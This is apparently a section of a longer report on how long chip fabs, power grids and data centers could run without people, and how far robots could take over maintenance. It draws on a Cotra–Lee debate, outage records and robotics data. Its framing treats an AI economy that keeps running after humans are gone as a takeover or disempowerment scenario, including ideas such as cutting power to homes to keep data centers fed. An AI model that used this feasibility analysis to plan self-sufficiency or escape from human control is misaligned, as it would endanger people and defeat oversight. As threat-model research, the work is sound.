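Malaysia handles about 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing. During a national lockdown that began in June 2021, the government let electronics factories operate with up to 60 percent of their staff, and outbreaks closed some plants completely for days at a time. Carmakers on other continents soon ran short of parts. Ford paused production of its best-selling pickup truck at its Kansas City plant that August and blamed a shortage caused by the pandemic in Malaysia.

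When Shanghai locked down for about two months in the spring of 2022, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and its rival Hua Hong kept their fabs there running with employees who lived on site, cut off from the rest of the city. SMIC had expected the outbreak to reduce its output for the quarter by about 5 percent. The loss was smaller, and revenue rose about 3 percent from the quarter before.

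This was partly because SMIC postponed annual maintenance at some of its fabs. Tools that are due for service can often run a little longer, so a fab can produce more for a few months by putting off maintenance. A short emergency is therefore a poor guide to the crew a fab needs permanently. The companies also had good reason to keep as many people inside as they could house, so the Shanghai case shows that a resident crew was enough, but not how small it could have been.

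The crews needed meals, bedding and medical tests. The fabs needed regular deliveries of gases and chemicals, and truck drivers needed special passes to bring these in. While many Shanghai residents struggled to buy food, the chipmakers fed their staff with supplies from outside. A fab with a few thousand people sealed inside still depended on farms, much as the space habitats described earlier depended on the power grid.

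The contrast with Malaysia probably has several causes. Packaging used more manual labor than making wafers, and Shanghai's chipmakers had government help to stay open, while the Malaysian authorities ordered plants with infected workers to close.

### Could anyone restart the fabs?

Some of what fab workers know is tacit knowledge, skill that experienced people have but haven't written down. In a conversation with Cotra published in June 2026, Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs.

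Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems on what the Taiwanese engineers know, because automating their work would be profitable. Alternatively, the AI might be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

New factories are the best available test of how easily companies can transfer this knowledge. TSMC began building its first advanced fab in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. By the summer of 2024, about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

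TSMC's fab in Arizona began production in late 2024. That October, the head of TSMC's American business said the share of working chips there was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, went from the start of construction to production in under three years. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, sent more than a hundred engineers to learn from IBM in New York State. In 2025, three years after its founding, it made its first experimental transistors of a very advanced type.

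These cases show that a new workforce can learn to run an advanced fab within a few years, which is evidence against the idea that only people in Taiwan can do it. But each workforce learned from experts, and in Lee's scenario the experts are gone. No one seems to have restarted an advanced fab without their help.

Lithography is a closer comparison, and it supports Lee. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, which included former ASML engineers, had spent years building an EUV machine, using parts from older ASML machines. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Restarting an existing machine should be much easier than building one, but a self-sufficient industry would eventually have to do both.

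There is also evidence for Cotra's first reply. TSMC registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, each of which somebody has written down. The company is combining generative AI with its experts' knowledge to detect process changes sooner, and turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software procedures. The Taiwanese news site TechNews reported in June 2026 that Samsung has built a platform that shares live production data with its equipment and parts suppliers, and that it regards this as groundwork for an unmanned fab.

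Such records capture decisions better than manual skill. A log can show that a technician replaced a seal and that the chamber then held its vacuum, but not how the technician felt that the seal was in the right place. Robots such as Dextro could help to close this gap, because each remote-controlled repair could be recorded to train an AI. TSMC plans its staff training on the principle that 70 percent of learning comes from experience, 20 percent from feedback and 10 percent from courses. That is a common management rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the company doesn't expect written material to be enough.

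The argument over profit is less clear. Lee doubts that replacing people would make fabs run dramatically faster, and without a speedup the main gain would be saved salaries. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about NT$42 million (roughly $1.3 million) per employee, many times what an engineer earns, so those savings would be small relative to revenue. Cotra answers that AI companies want far more chips than existing fabs can make, and that automation would let chipmakers build and staff new fabs faster. The Arizona delay supports Cotra, since a shortage of skilled installers held back a fab whose output customers were waiting for. It also shows that robots would need to learn installation, one of the least automated jobs in the industry, to enable that expansion.

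Cotra's second reply, trial and error, depends on how quickly trials produce results. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an AI that waited for each result before trying again would get four attempts a year. It could run many more trials by testing a few steps at a time, which takes days, and by trying different settings on many wafers at once. TSMC's four largest sites can start about 36,000 wafers a day. Greater intelligence would also help an AI choose better experiments, but it wouldn't make a film grow faster or a chamber pump down sooner.

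All of those experiments need working tools, and the tools would be failing while the AI learned to repair them. Whether the work is automated before or after the staff disappear therefore matters more than the AI's intelligence. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate the physical work while experts are still there to correct mistakes, in which case a fab might never need restarting. If the staff disappeared first, decades seems too long an estimate for restarting a fab that still had its recipes, records and spare parts. Decades is more plausible for restarting the whole supply chain, because someone would also have to relearn how to make the mirrors, photoresist and lithography machines.

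## How far electricity supply runs without people

Mines, chip factories and data centers all stop without electricity. Some power stations already run for days with nobody on site, but the grid that connects them is harder to automate fully. A fault in one place can black out a whole region within minutes, and the wires are exposed to storms and trees.

### Staff, fuel and repairs

Jenson, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies*, estimated how many people work at typical American power stations of each type. Their figures work out to the following numbers of workers per 100 megawatts (MW):

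| Type | On site, per 100 MW of capacity | On site, per 100 MW of average output | Same, with fuel workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 54 | 58 | 70 |
| Coal | 14 | 34 | 89 |
| Gas | 4 | 7 | 45 |
| Wind | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Solar | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Hydro | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Comparing plants by average output is fairer, because over a year a solar farm produces only about 23 percent of its maximum, while a nuclear plant produces 93 percent. Per unit of average output, gas plants have the fewest people on site, but most of the workers they rely on are at gas wells and along pipelines.

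The on-site figures count only workers at the plant, so they leave out staff in distant control rooms and repair crews who travel between sites. Solar and hydro probably depend on these workers more than the table suggests. Jenson and colleagues entered zero workers for grid batteries only because they found no data.

Vinoski's *The Nuclear Workforce* gives a more recent breakdown by job for nuclear plants. It puts American nuclear generation at about 57,900 workers, of whom roughly a fifth are operators and technicians and nearly a tenth are security guards. A reactor can make electricity without guards but not without licensed operators, who take 18 to 24 months to train. The industry association NEI expects smaller reactors to need about as many workers per megawatt as large ones, although Vinoski cites one design that should need fewer.

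Fuel and maintenance set the limit on how long each type could go without visitors:

| Type | Fuel for a typical plant | Usual maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (1,000 MW) | About 20 tonnes a year | Overhaul at each refueling, every 18 to 24 months |
| Coal (1,000 MW) | About 6,600 tons a day | Overhaul every year or two, with boiler leaks in between |
| Gas (600 MW) | Constant flow from a pipeline | Inspection of the turbine's hottest parts about every three years of running |
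| Hydro | River water | Yearly inspection, with a major overhaul after decades |
| Wind | None | Service once or twice a year, plus repairs |
| Solar | None | A few visits a year, with new inverters after 10 to 15 years |

A coal plant of this size needs a full trainload of coal every couple of days. A nuclear plant can go more than a year without a delivery, but refueling then takes hundreds of specialists, according to Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025), in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*.

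### Plants with nobody on site

In the American estimates, a typical 100 MW hydro plant has three workers and a 50 MW solar farm has about one. That is too few to cover every shift, so both must run with nobody on site for much of the week. Operators watch them from a control room that may be hundreds of kilometers away.

Workers visit solar farms to mow the grass and replace failed inverters, which convert the panels' output into the alternating current that the grid uses. Wind technicians climb turbine towers to change filters, check bolts and repair blades. At hydro plants, crews clear branches from the screens that protect the turbines.

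Some gas plants can also run for a while without people. In the reader's-question column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una, a power engineer, describes a plant with simple gas turbines, which resemble jet engines, that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. The operators only lowered its output at night and raised it in the morning. Coal plants need much more attention. In SDStaff Una's experience, their control rooms get a critical alarm every one to three hours.

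### Balancing the grid

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce what customers use from one second to the next. If customers use more, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 50 hertz in most countries and 60 in others. Automatic controls start raising output within seconds. If that isn't enough, relays disconnect some customers. If the frequency keeps falling, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

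Human operators plan for repairs, forecast demand, and take over when something happens that the software can't handle. NYISO, which runs New York State's grid, has seven operators on each shift. In NYISO's *Wes Yeomans on Staying Calm, Sequestering Operators*, Yeomans, its head of operations at the time, compared them to airline pilots. The comparison fits because an autopilot also handles most of the routine work and leaves emergencies to people.

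In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand for heating and froze equipment at power stations. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) recounts that operators had to cut off customers to bring demand down to the available supply. The grid came within five minutes of collapsing completely. Software could have made the same cuts, and automatic relays were ready to make some of them, but operators also had to call power stations and decide how much load each utility should drop.

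### Living at the control center

The COVID-19 pandemic forced grid companies to decide which jobs they could not leave empty. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 of its staff moved into trailers at its two control centers on March 23, 2020, and stayed for about eight weeks. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers. One center worked days and the other nights, so that an infection at one would not spread to the other.

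Demand was unusually low because fewer people were going to work. Voltage can rise too high when power stations stay connected but customers use little power, so the operators spent much of their time keeping voltage within safe limits.

Control rooms were a priority because one infection could send a whole shift into quarantine. Mulhall and colleagues warn that an energy company without a good plan could run out of operators in a few weeks. PJM's *Best practices for control centers to limit the spread of the coronavirus*, guidance from the largest American grid operator, raises the option of a "dirty" control room, where operators who had tested positive but had no symptoms would keep working.

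Keeping New York's lights on took more than thirty-seven people. *COVID-19 and the Power Sector*, from IPPNY, the state's association of power producers, reports that NYISO also supported travel exemptions for power station staff, whom it considered crucial to reliability. Line crews kept working too. CIDRAP's *Pandemic influenza, electricity, and coal supply chain*, an older plan for pandemic flu, asked the US government to give top priority for vaccines and antiviral drugs to coal miners, who work further back in the supply chain.

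These plans identify the workers whose absence would affect the grid within days or weeks. They are less informative about jobs whose absence would take longer to matter, such as building transformers, because everyone expected the emergency to end.

### Lines, trees and transformers

Utilities can put off trimming trees near power lines for a while, but the delay can suddenly cause a failure. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility had let grow too tall, and a software fault kept its operators from noticing in time. The failures spread through the northeastern United States and Ontario, shutting down more than 265 power stations and cutting off about 50 million people. Operators kept an island of nearly 6,000 MW running in western New York, which later helped to restart the rest of the grid. SDStaff Una argues that the island would not have formed without the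 operators.

American utilities spend billions of dollars a year cutting trees and branches. They also have to replace rotten poles and cracked insulators, and rebuild lines after storms, usually with crews from several states.

Large transformers change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. They last for decades but are hard to replace. One can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and moving it may take a special railcar and months of planning. Factory workers still wind many of the copper coils by hand. Buyers in the mid-2020s commonly waited two to three years for delivery. A grid without people could run for years on its existing transformers if none failed, but it could not replace any that did.

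Restarting a dead grid is also difficult, because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with stations that can start without outside power, often hydro plants, then use them to energize a line and start the next station. At each step they connect just enough customers to keep supply and demand in balance. After Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, engineers restored the Spanish transmission grid in about 16 hours, with help from hydro plants and connections to France and Morocco. That was fast, but it required trained staff at many sites and working grids in neighboring countries.

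### Robots on the grid

Robots already do some of this work. State Grid, the company that runs most of China's grid, has hundreds of robots that connect and disconnect live wires on local power lines, and these robots have completed tens of thousands of jobs. Each robot works from a raised platform, which keeps the crew away from the current. People still drive the truck, set up the platform and supervise.

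American line crews use remote-controlled arms to hold live cables while they replace the insulators or poles underneath. In 2024, West Japan Railway began using a machine with a humanoid upper body on the end of a crane to repair overhead railway wires and trim branches. An operator in the cab controls its arms.

Cleaning solar panels needs less supervision. The Israeli company Ecoppia makes robots that travel along rows of panels at night and brush off the dust without water. They clean several gigawatts of solar farms, mostly in deserts. That is well under 1 percent of the world's solar capacity, though other companies make similar machines and panels in many rainy places need little cleaning.

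Inspection is the most automated of these jobs. Florida Power & Light, for example, keeps drones in weatherproof boxes near its equipment, and they can take off without a pilot on site. Drones can spot a cracked insulator or an overheating joint much faster than a crew on foot. Finding more faults can create more work for the people who fix them.

### If everyone left

SDStaff Una estimated how long American and Canadian power stations would run if their staff disappeared within a few hours and had no time to prepare. The last row below is a rougher estimate for a solar farm that supplies one site through its own batteries:

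| Source | Time without people | Likely reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours at many plants | An unanswered alarm or no coal in the bunkers |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator |
| Hydro | Days to weeks | Equipment failure |
| Isolated solar with batteries | Months to a few years | Failure of an inverter, battery or cooling system |

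Most customers would lose power sooner than the table suggests, because the failure of one station can shut down others. SDStaff Una expects scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours and the loss of nearly the whole grid within 24. National Geographic also expects fossil-fuel plants to shut down within a day.

Both estimates are informed guesses, since nobody has tried running a grid without people. The engineer's column dates from when coal supplied about half of American electricity, compared with roughly a sixth now. Gas has replaced much of it, and gas plants need less attention, so the grid might last somewhat longer today. But some pipelines use electric pumps, so a local blackout could cut off the gas supply to power stations elsewhere.

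Most solar farms would stop supplying power if the grid collapsed, even in full sun, because their inverters follow the grid's frequency and switch off without it. The estimate of months or years applies only to a site with inverters that can set their own frequency, enough batteries for the night, and no connection to a failing grid. Few large data centers have such a supply, and most rely on backup diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or two.

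Nuclear plants still need cooling after they shut down, because their fuel keeps producing heat. American plants typically store enough diesel to run the cooling pumps for about a week. If the pumps then stopped, the fuel could melt and release radiation, which damages electronics as well as people.

### Cutting off other customers

All these estimates assume that the grid still serves all its customers. With some warning, whoever controlled it could disconnect homes and most businesses to save fuel for data centers and a few essential factories. They could also split the grid into islands so that one failure would not spread, and turn off alarms that shut plants down for minor reasons. SDStaff Una thinks that under such a plan, with a reduced crew still at work, nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refueling, and coal plants for six months or more on the coal they had.

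American power stations had 97 million tons of coal at the end of September 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Stocks at typical plants would last 111 to 114 days if burned at the average rate of the previous three years. At about 1.5 megawatt-hours per ton, the ratio in Jenson and colleagues' figures, the whole stockpile would generate almost 150 terawatt-hours. That would cover all American electricity sales for only 12 days, but it could run ten 1,000 MW data centers for about 20 months.

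Equipment would last longer too. If only one plant in ten had to run, the other nine could replace it or supply spare parts.

If demand for power fell, the number of workers needed to supply it would fall far more slowly. Mulhall and colleagues considered which workers a country would need to keep making protective equipment in a severe pandemic. They estimated that the factories and their supporting services would use about half a percent of the country's energy, but assumed that supplying it would still take 1 to 10 percent of the country's energy workers. Most coal plants, for example, would still need someone to bulldoze coal from the pile to the conveyor.

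### How fast the chips would wear out

A data center that kept its power would slowly lose its chips. If a fixed share f of them fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is:

N(t) = N₀(1 − f)ᵗ

N₀ is the starting number. One source for f is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained a language model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, 148 GPU faults and 72 GPU memory faults interrupted the training. That is 1.3 percent of the chips, or about 9 percent a year, which is also TrendForce's figure. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have about 62,000 left after five years and 39,000 after ten. It would lose half in a little over seven years.

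This is close to AI Impacts' GPU lifetime of five to seven years, but the two figures measure different things. With a constant failure rate, the chips would not all fail at the same age, and a quarter would still be running after almost 15 years. Other short lifetimes come from accounting: large cloud companies write off their servers over about six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. An AI that could not buy newer chips would have no reason to throw the old ones away.

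More recent data suggest slower wear. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a later Meta cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' processors and main memory caused 30 percent of them. With eight GPUs per server, those faults would affect about 3 percent of GPUs a year, and at that rate half would last 21 years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites data from the Titan supercomputer, where more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the coolest position survived for three years.

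Counting faults in this way can overstate the loss, since some GPUs work again after a restart. It can also understate the loss, because GPUs share other parts. If one bad GPU took all eight in its server out of use, an annual failure rate of 9 percent per GPU would disable half the servers in 11 months and 53 percent in a year. Software can often avoid this by working around the bad chip. Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions during Meta's 54-day run required significant manual work. Chips that produce wrong results without failing are harder to handle. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to just seven servers, and some investigations took days.

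In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed steel cylinder containing 855 servers off the coast of Scotland and left it there for about two years, with nobody able to reach the servers. Six failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye Natick*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports a failure rate one-eighth of that on land. Microsoft thought this was probably because the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder prevented corrosion and no people were there to bump into things.

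The undersea failure rate, about 0.35 percent a year, is not a reliable basis for long-term forecasts, because fans, power supplies and solder joints wear out with age and two years is too short to show it. At that rate, half the servers would last almost 200 years. The servers also weren't modern AI machines, which run much hotter. But the result suggests that a sealed data center could go several years without a technician. It would still need electricity, which the cylinder off Scotland got through a cable from the shore.

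## Whether robots can take over the remaining work

A sealed data center can go years without a technician because almost nothing inside it moves. In mines, chip factories and power grids, by contrast, most of the jobs that still need people involve reaching a worn or broken part, often in an awkward place, and replacing it by hand. The robots those industries already use mostly repeat a single task. Taking over the remaining jobs would require either a special machine for each one or a general-purpose robot, meaning one that can do many different physical jobs, including unfamiliar ones, whether or not it looks human.

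### Five million industrial robots

Nearly all factory robots are specialized. *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of motion. In practice, this is usually an arm on a fixed base. It welds, paints or moves parts that arrive in the same position every time because engineers have set up everything around it that way. If a part arrives upside down, the arm may have to stop until a person turns it over.

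Factories had a record 5 million of these robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. They installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59 percent of them in China. The total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots made up for old ones leaving service. (IFR assumes that a robot lasts 12 years.)

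A few industries buy most industrial robots. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took about 72 percent of the robots China installed in 2025, based on figures in Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). These industries make large numbers of nearly identical things indoors, which suits a robot arm fixed in place. A crew repairing power lines, by contrast, works with a different pole, slope and fault each time.

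### Why robot density is a poor guide

The usual measure of a country's automation is robot density, which IFR defines as the number of robots per 10,000 employees. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade report, gives the figures for manufacturing in 2025:

| | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
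| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 workers, doesn't measure what would happen if the workers left. A factory with 100 robots and 1,000 workers has a density of 1,000. If it moves its wiring work and 500 jobs to a supplier abroad, its density doubles, although robots haven't taken over any of the work.

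The employee count in robot density also covers only factory workers, so it leaves out miners, truck drivers and power-line crews. The robot count leaves out driverless trucks and the vehicles that carry wafers around a chip factory. A chemical plant run from a control room could have very few workers and a robot density of zero.

China's figure also depends heavily on how workers are counted. IFR put the country's density at 470 in 2023. The number of robots there has grown since then, so the much lower figure for 2025 presumably comes from a larger workforce estimate.

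Even a very high robot density would leave some people in place, because someone has to bring work to fixed robots. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee points out that a simple robot can often do 90 percent of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A general-purpose robot would have to take over that person's share of the task. Lee expects people and robots to keep working together on most tasks for a long time, because the simple robot is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid.

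### Humanoid robots at work

Most companies that hope to build such a robot are making humanoids, because factories and tools already suit the human body. IFR counted humanoids for the first time in 2026. It reported sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimeters) in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's copy of its press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Factories installed more than 80 times as many ordinary industrial robots that year.

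Other counts are higher. The Chinese company Unitree said it alone shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but its popular G1 is only about 130 centimeters tall, and IFR excludes robots for consumers and armies. Sales are growing quickly. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates companies will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. Another Chinese company, AgiBot, shipped more than Unitree in the first half of the year, according to market researchers cited in Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*.

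Few of these robots have replaced a worker. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies that wanted data for training AI had bought many of the 2025 robots. Carmakers were testing at most tens of them per plant. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots mostly perform at commercial shows or serve researchers, and are not yet used on a large scale in production. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was not yet doing useful work in the company's factories in any material way.

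The American company Figure has published one of the more detailed accounts of robots doing a real job. Over about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, its robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running, or about one every 50 seconds, and the company reported that they placed more than 99 percent correctly. Lee's person with the box does the same job. The robots did this single task with the same few parts, in a place that engineers had prepared.

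Figures for speed are scarce. UBTech, a Chinese company that sells humanoids to carmakers, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its latest model was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. A robot may make up for its slower pace by working nights, but at 40 percent of a person's speed it would do a little under ten hours of human work in 24 hours, and only if it never stopped to charge or wait for help.

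The share of humanoid robots' work that people do by remote control is even harder to establish. IFR says that most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often need a remote operator, but it gives no percentage. Demonstrations can mislead. When Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event in October 2024, employees were controlling much of what they did.

### Hands or control

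Cotra and Binder think the main limit on robots is control, the ability to see what is happening and decide how to move. If so, better AI could make existing bodies much more useful, much as better software let ordinary cars drive themselves. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

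One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its control is to have a skilled person operate it. If the person can do the job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the body is good enough and the control needs to improve. If the person can't, better AI may not help much.

Surgery is strong evidence that control limits robots more than hardware does. Surgeons have performed millions of operations through the da Vinci robot, and until 2024 they had almost no sense of touch and judged force from how the tissue moved on a screen. Researchers at Stanford University built a much cheaper two-armed robot on wheels, Mobile ALOHA, for about $32,000. People controlling it cooked shrimp repeatedly to provide training examples. When software trained on those examples controlled the same arms, it succeeded at the task 40 percent of the time.

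Binder adds the example of split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers that open when the wearer pulls a cable. People who have lost a hand use them to farm and weld. The example is good, but it slightly overstates the case for robots. Wearers can feel the cable's tension through a shoulder harness, which gives them some sense of how hard they are gripping, and most also have a normal hand.

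Brooks's argument is about touch. The human hand has around 17,000 touch sensors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With numb fingertips, the same person took roughly four times as long, even though their muscles and brain were working normally.

Each side can use this result. The loss of touch made an easy job clumsy, as Brooks says, but the person still lit the match. Working at a quarter of the speed would matter a great deal to a company that pays for its robots by the hour, but perhaps not to an AI population with plenty of robots and no human competitors.

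Brooks's second objection concerns training. AI learned to handle speech and images from huge stores of recordings, but nobody has comparable records of what hands feel. Most companies train humanoids on video or on the movements of remote operators, and video does not record the force of a grip. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, mentions the common reply that a robot hand might combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared or other senses that people lack. Self-driving cars similarly add lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

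Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, agrees with Cotra and said in 2025 that hardware was already good enough and that AI models were the main problem. The company's spending fits this. Its research costs rose 250 percent in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, mainly because of work on AI, and it has set aside nearly half of the money from its stock market listing for robot models, according to Yicai Global. Unitree's strength in hardware gives it a better start, but it must still pay for models, data and computing, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Unitree sells robot bodies, so it has a reason to call them adequate. Brooks, co-founder and chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, has the opposite interest.

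Evidence from remote operation shows that current robot bodies could do far more with better software, so Cotra and Binder seem right about most of what robots can't do today. Lee and Brooks are more persuasive about the hardest jobs, such as seating a seal inside an etching chamber or threading a cable through a crowded cabinet, where workers often can't see what their fingers are touching. Cotra told Lee that learning more about touch and other physical limits would be a priority in updating the forecast.

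Industry could also adapt the work to suit robots. Binder notes that a robot's tool doesn't need a handle or a trigger, because it can attach directly to the arm. Bolts and connectors could be redesigned for robots too. But this is easy only for new equipment. The transformers, mills and pipes already in place were made for human hands, and many of them will last for decades.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

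A robot that has practiced a job for months is of little use to a mine if the next breakdown is different. Researchers test whether robots can handle such differences by changing the room, the objects or the task after training.

So far, robots have adapted to new rooms more easily than to other changes. In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on data that included robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in about 100 places, then tested it in homes that were not in the data. It did almost as well as a comparison model that had been trained in the test homes. But the jobs were familiar, such as putting dishes in a sink.

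Results are worse when outsiders choose the task. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in more than 300 trials in their laboratory, using everyday objects and their own instructions. On average it got about 42 percent of the way through a task. It sometimes froze partway, and it had trouble estimating how far its gripper was from an object.

Long tasks are even harder for robots. Stanford's 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge gave teams 50 household chores to complete in a detailed simulation, along with 10,000 human demonstrations. The winning team scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

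Robots improve a great deal with practice. Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence let a newer model, π*0.6, attempt jobs on its own while people stepped in to correct mistakes, then trained it on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work it finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The Toyota Research Institute found that a model with broad earlier training needed only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations to learn a new task as a model trained from scratch. Its evaluators ran 1,800 real-world trials without knowing which model they were watching, a precaution that robotics researchers often skip.

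These systems all date from 2025, and AI has improved rapidly since, so their scores are a better guide to which problems are hard than to what the best robots can do now. In October 2026, Unitree still listed perception, stable movement and a shortage of data among the obstacles to large-scale use.

Noticing and correcting mistakes may matter more than avoiding them. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes only 36 percent of repairs. If it can recognize a failed step and try once more, with the same chance of success, it completes 95 percent. Retrying only works for mistakes the robot can undo. It can pick up a dropped bolt, but it can't undo a crack in a ceramic part, and restoring a lost vacuum in a chamber takes hours of pumping.

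### Wear and repair

Lee also doubts that robots would be durable enough. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, and thinks no business would want it. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists reliability and efficiency as things humanoids still have to prove.

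Makers of industrial arms often advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures. Humanoid makers rarely publish a comparable number. Figure didn't for its robots at BMW, but it did say that the forearm broke most. The forearm has to fit motors, wiring and electronics into a small space that gets hot. He Xiaopeng, the head of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, said in November 2025 that a robot hand driving screws in a factory lasted only about a month. XPeng decided to try its humanoids as guides and shop assistants first.

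Battery life also limits robots. A G1 runs for about two hours on a charge. Some newer humanoids can change their own batteries, but somebody still has to maintain the charging station.

Low speed is easier to afford than a short life. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. At 40 percent of a person's speed, it would do $12 worth of work an hour and take 2,500 hours, or about 15 weeks. That is still a very good investment. But if it wore out after 1,000 hours, it would have done only $12,000 worth of work, before paying for electricity or repairs. (The price is realistic. Unitree sells the G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell Optimus for $20,000.)

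For a machine economy without people, the more important question is whether robots could keep up with their own repairs. The share of all robot working time that repairs would take is:

R / (s × M)

- R is the number of hours a skilled person would need for an average repair.
- s is the robots' speed compared with that person.
- M is the average number of hours a robot works between failures.

Suppose a repair takes a person five hours and robots work at 40 percent of human speed, so they need 12.5 hours. If each robot breaks down after a week (168 hours) of continuous work, repairs take about 7 percent of all robot time. If each breaks down after ten hours, repairs would take 125 percent, more time than the robots have, and they would soon stop working. One breakdown a week, Lee's figure, would therefore deter paying customers but wouldn't stop robots from maintaining themselves. Lee accepts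 something like this for small numbers, saying an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could keep repairing or replacing them.

The formula assumes that robots can do the repairs. This is a strong assumption, because the hand, which breaks most often, may also be the hardest part to fix. Rebuilding one means handling tiny gears, thin cables and delicate sensors. A robot might be able to unclip a worn hand and attach a new one, but a factory would then have to supply the new hands, at a rate of one a month for each hand in use if XPeng's experience is typical.

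Lee also gives an example of a robot that worked but spread slowly. Starship's delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. When Lee first wrote about them, they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee is not sure why, but suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and low profits all played a part.

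### Robots that build robots

Robots already help to make other robots. The best-known case is a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc has run since 2001 at its factory complex near Mount Fuji. According to figures that writers on automation have repeated for two decades, robots there make about 50 robots a day and can work unsupervised for up to 30 days.

Fanuc's machines can run unattended for thirty days, but only if nothing breaks and the parts last. People have to fill the storage racks and check the machines before each run and again afterward. Fanuc as a whole employs about 10,000 people, many of them engineers, sales staff and service technicians.

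An industrial arm also contains many things that its maker doesn't produce. The main ones usually come from these places:

| Part or work | Usual source |
|---|---|
| Motors and controllers | Fanuc makes its own, using chips, magnets and copper wire from suppliers |
| Precision gears for the joints | Specialists such as Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive, both Japanese |
| Metal castings for the arm | Foundries |
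| Bearings, seals and grease | Specialist manufacturers and chemical companies |
| Cables | Cable makers, which still do much of the assembly by hand |
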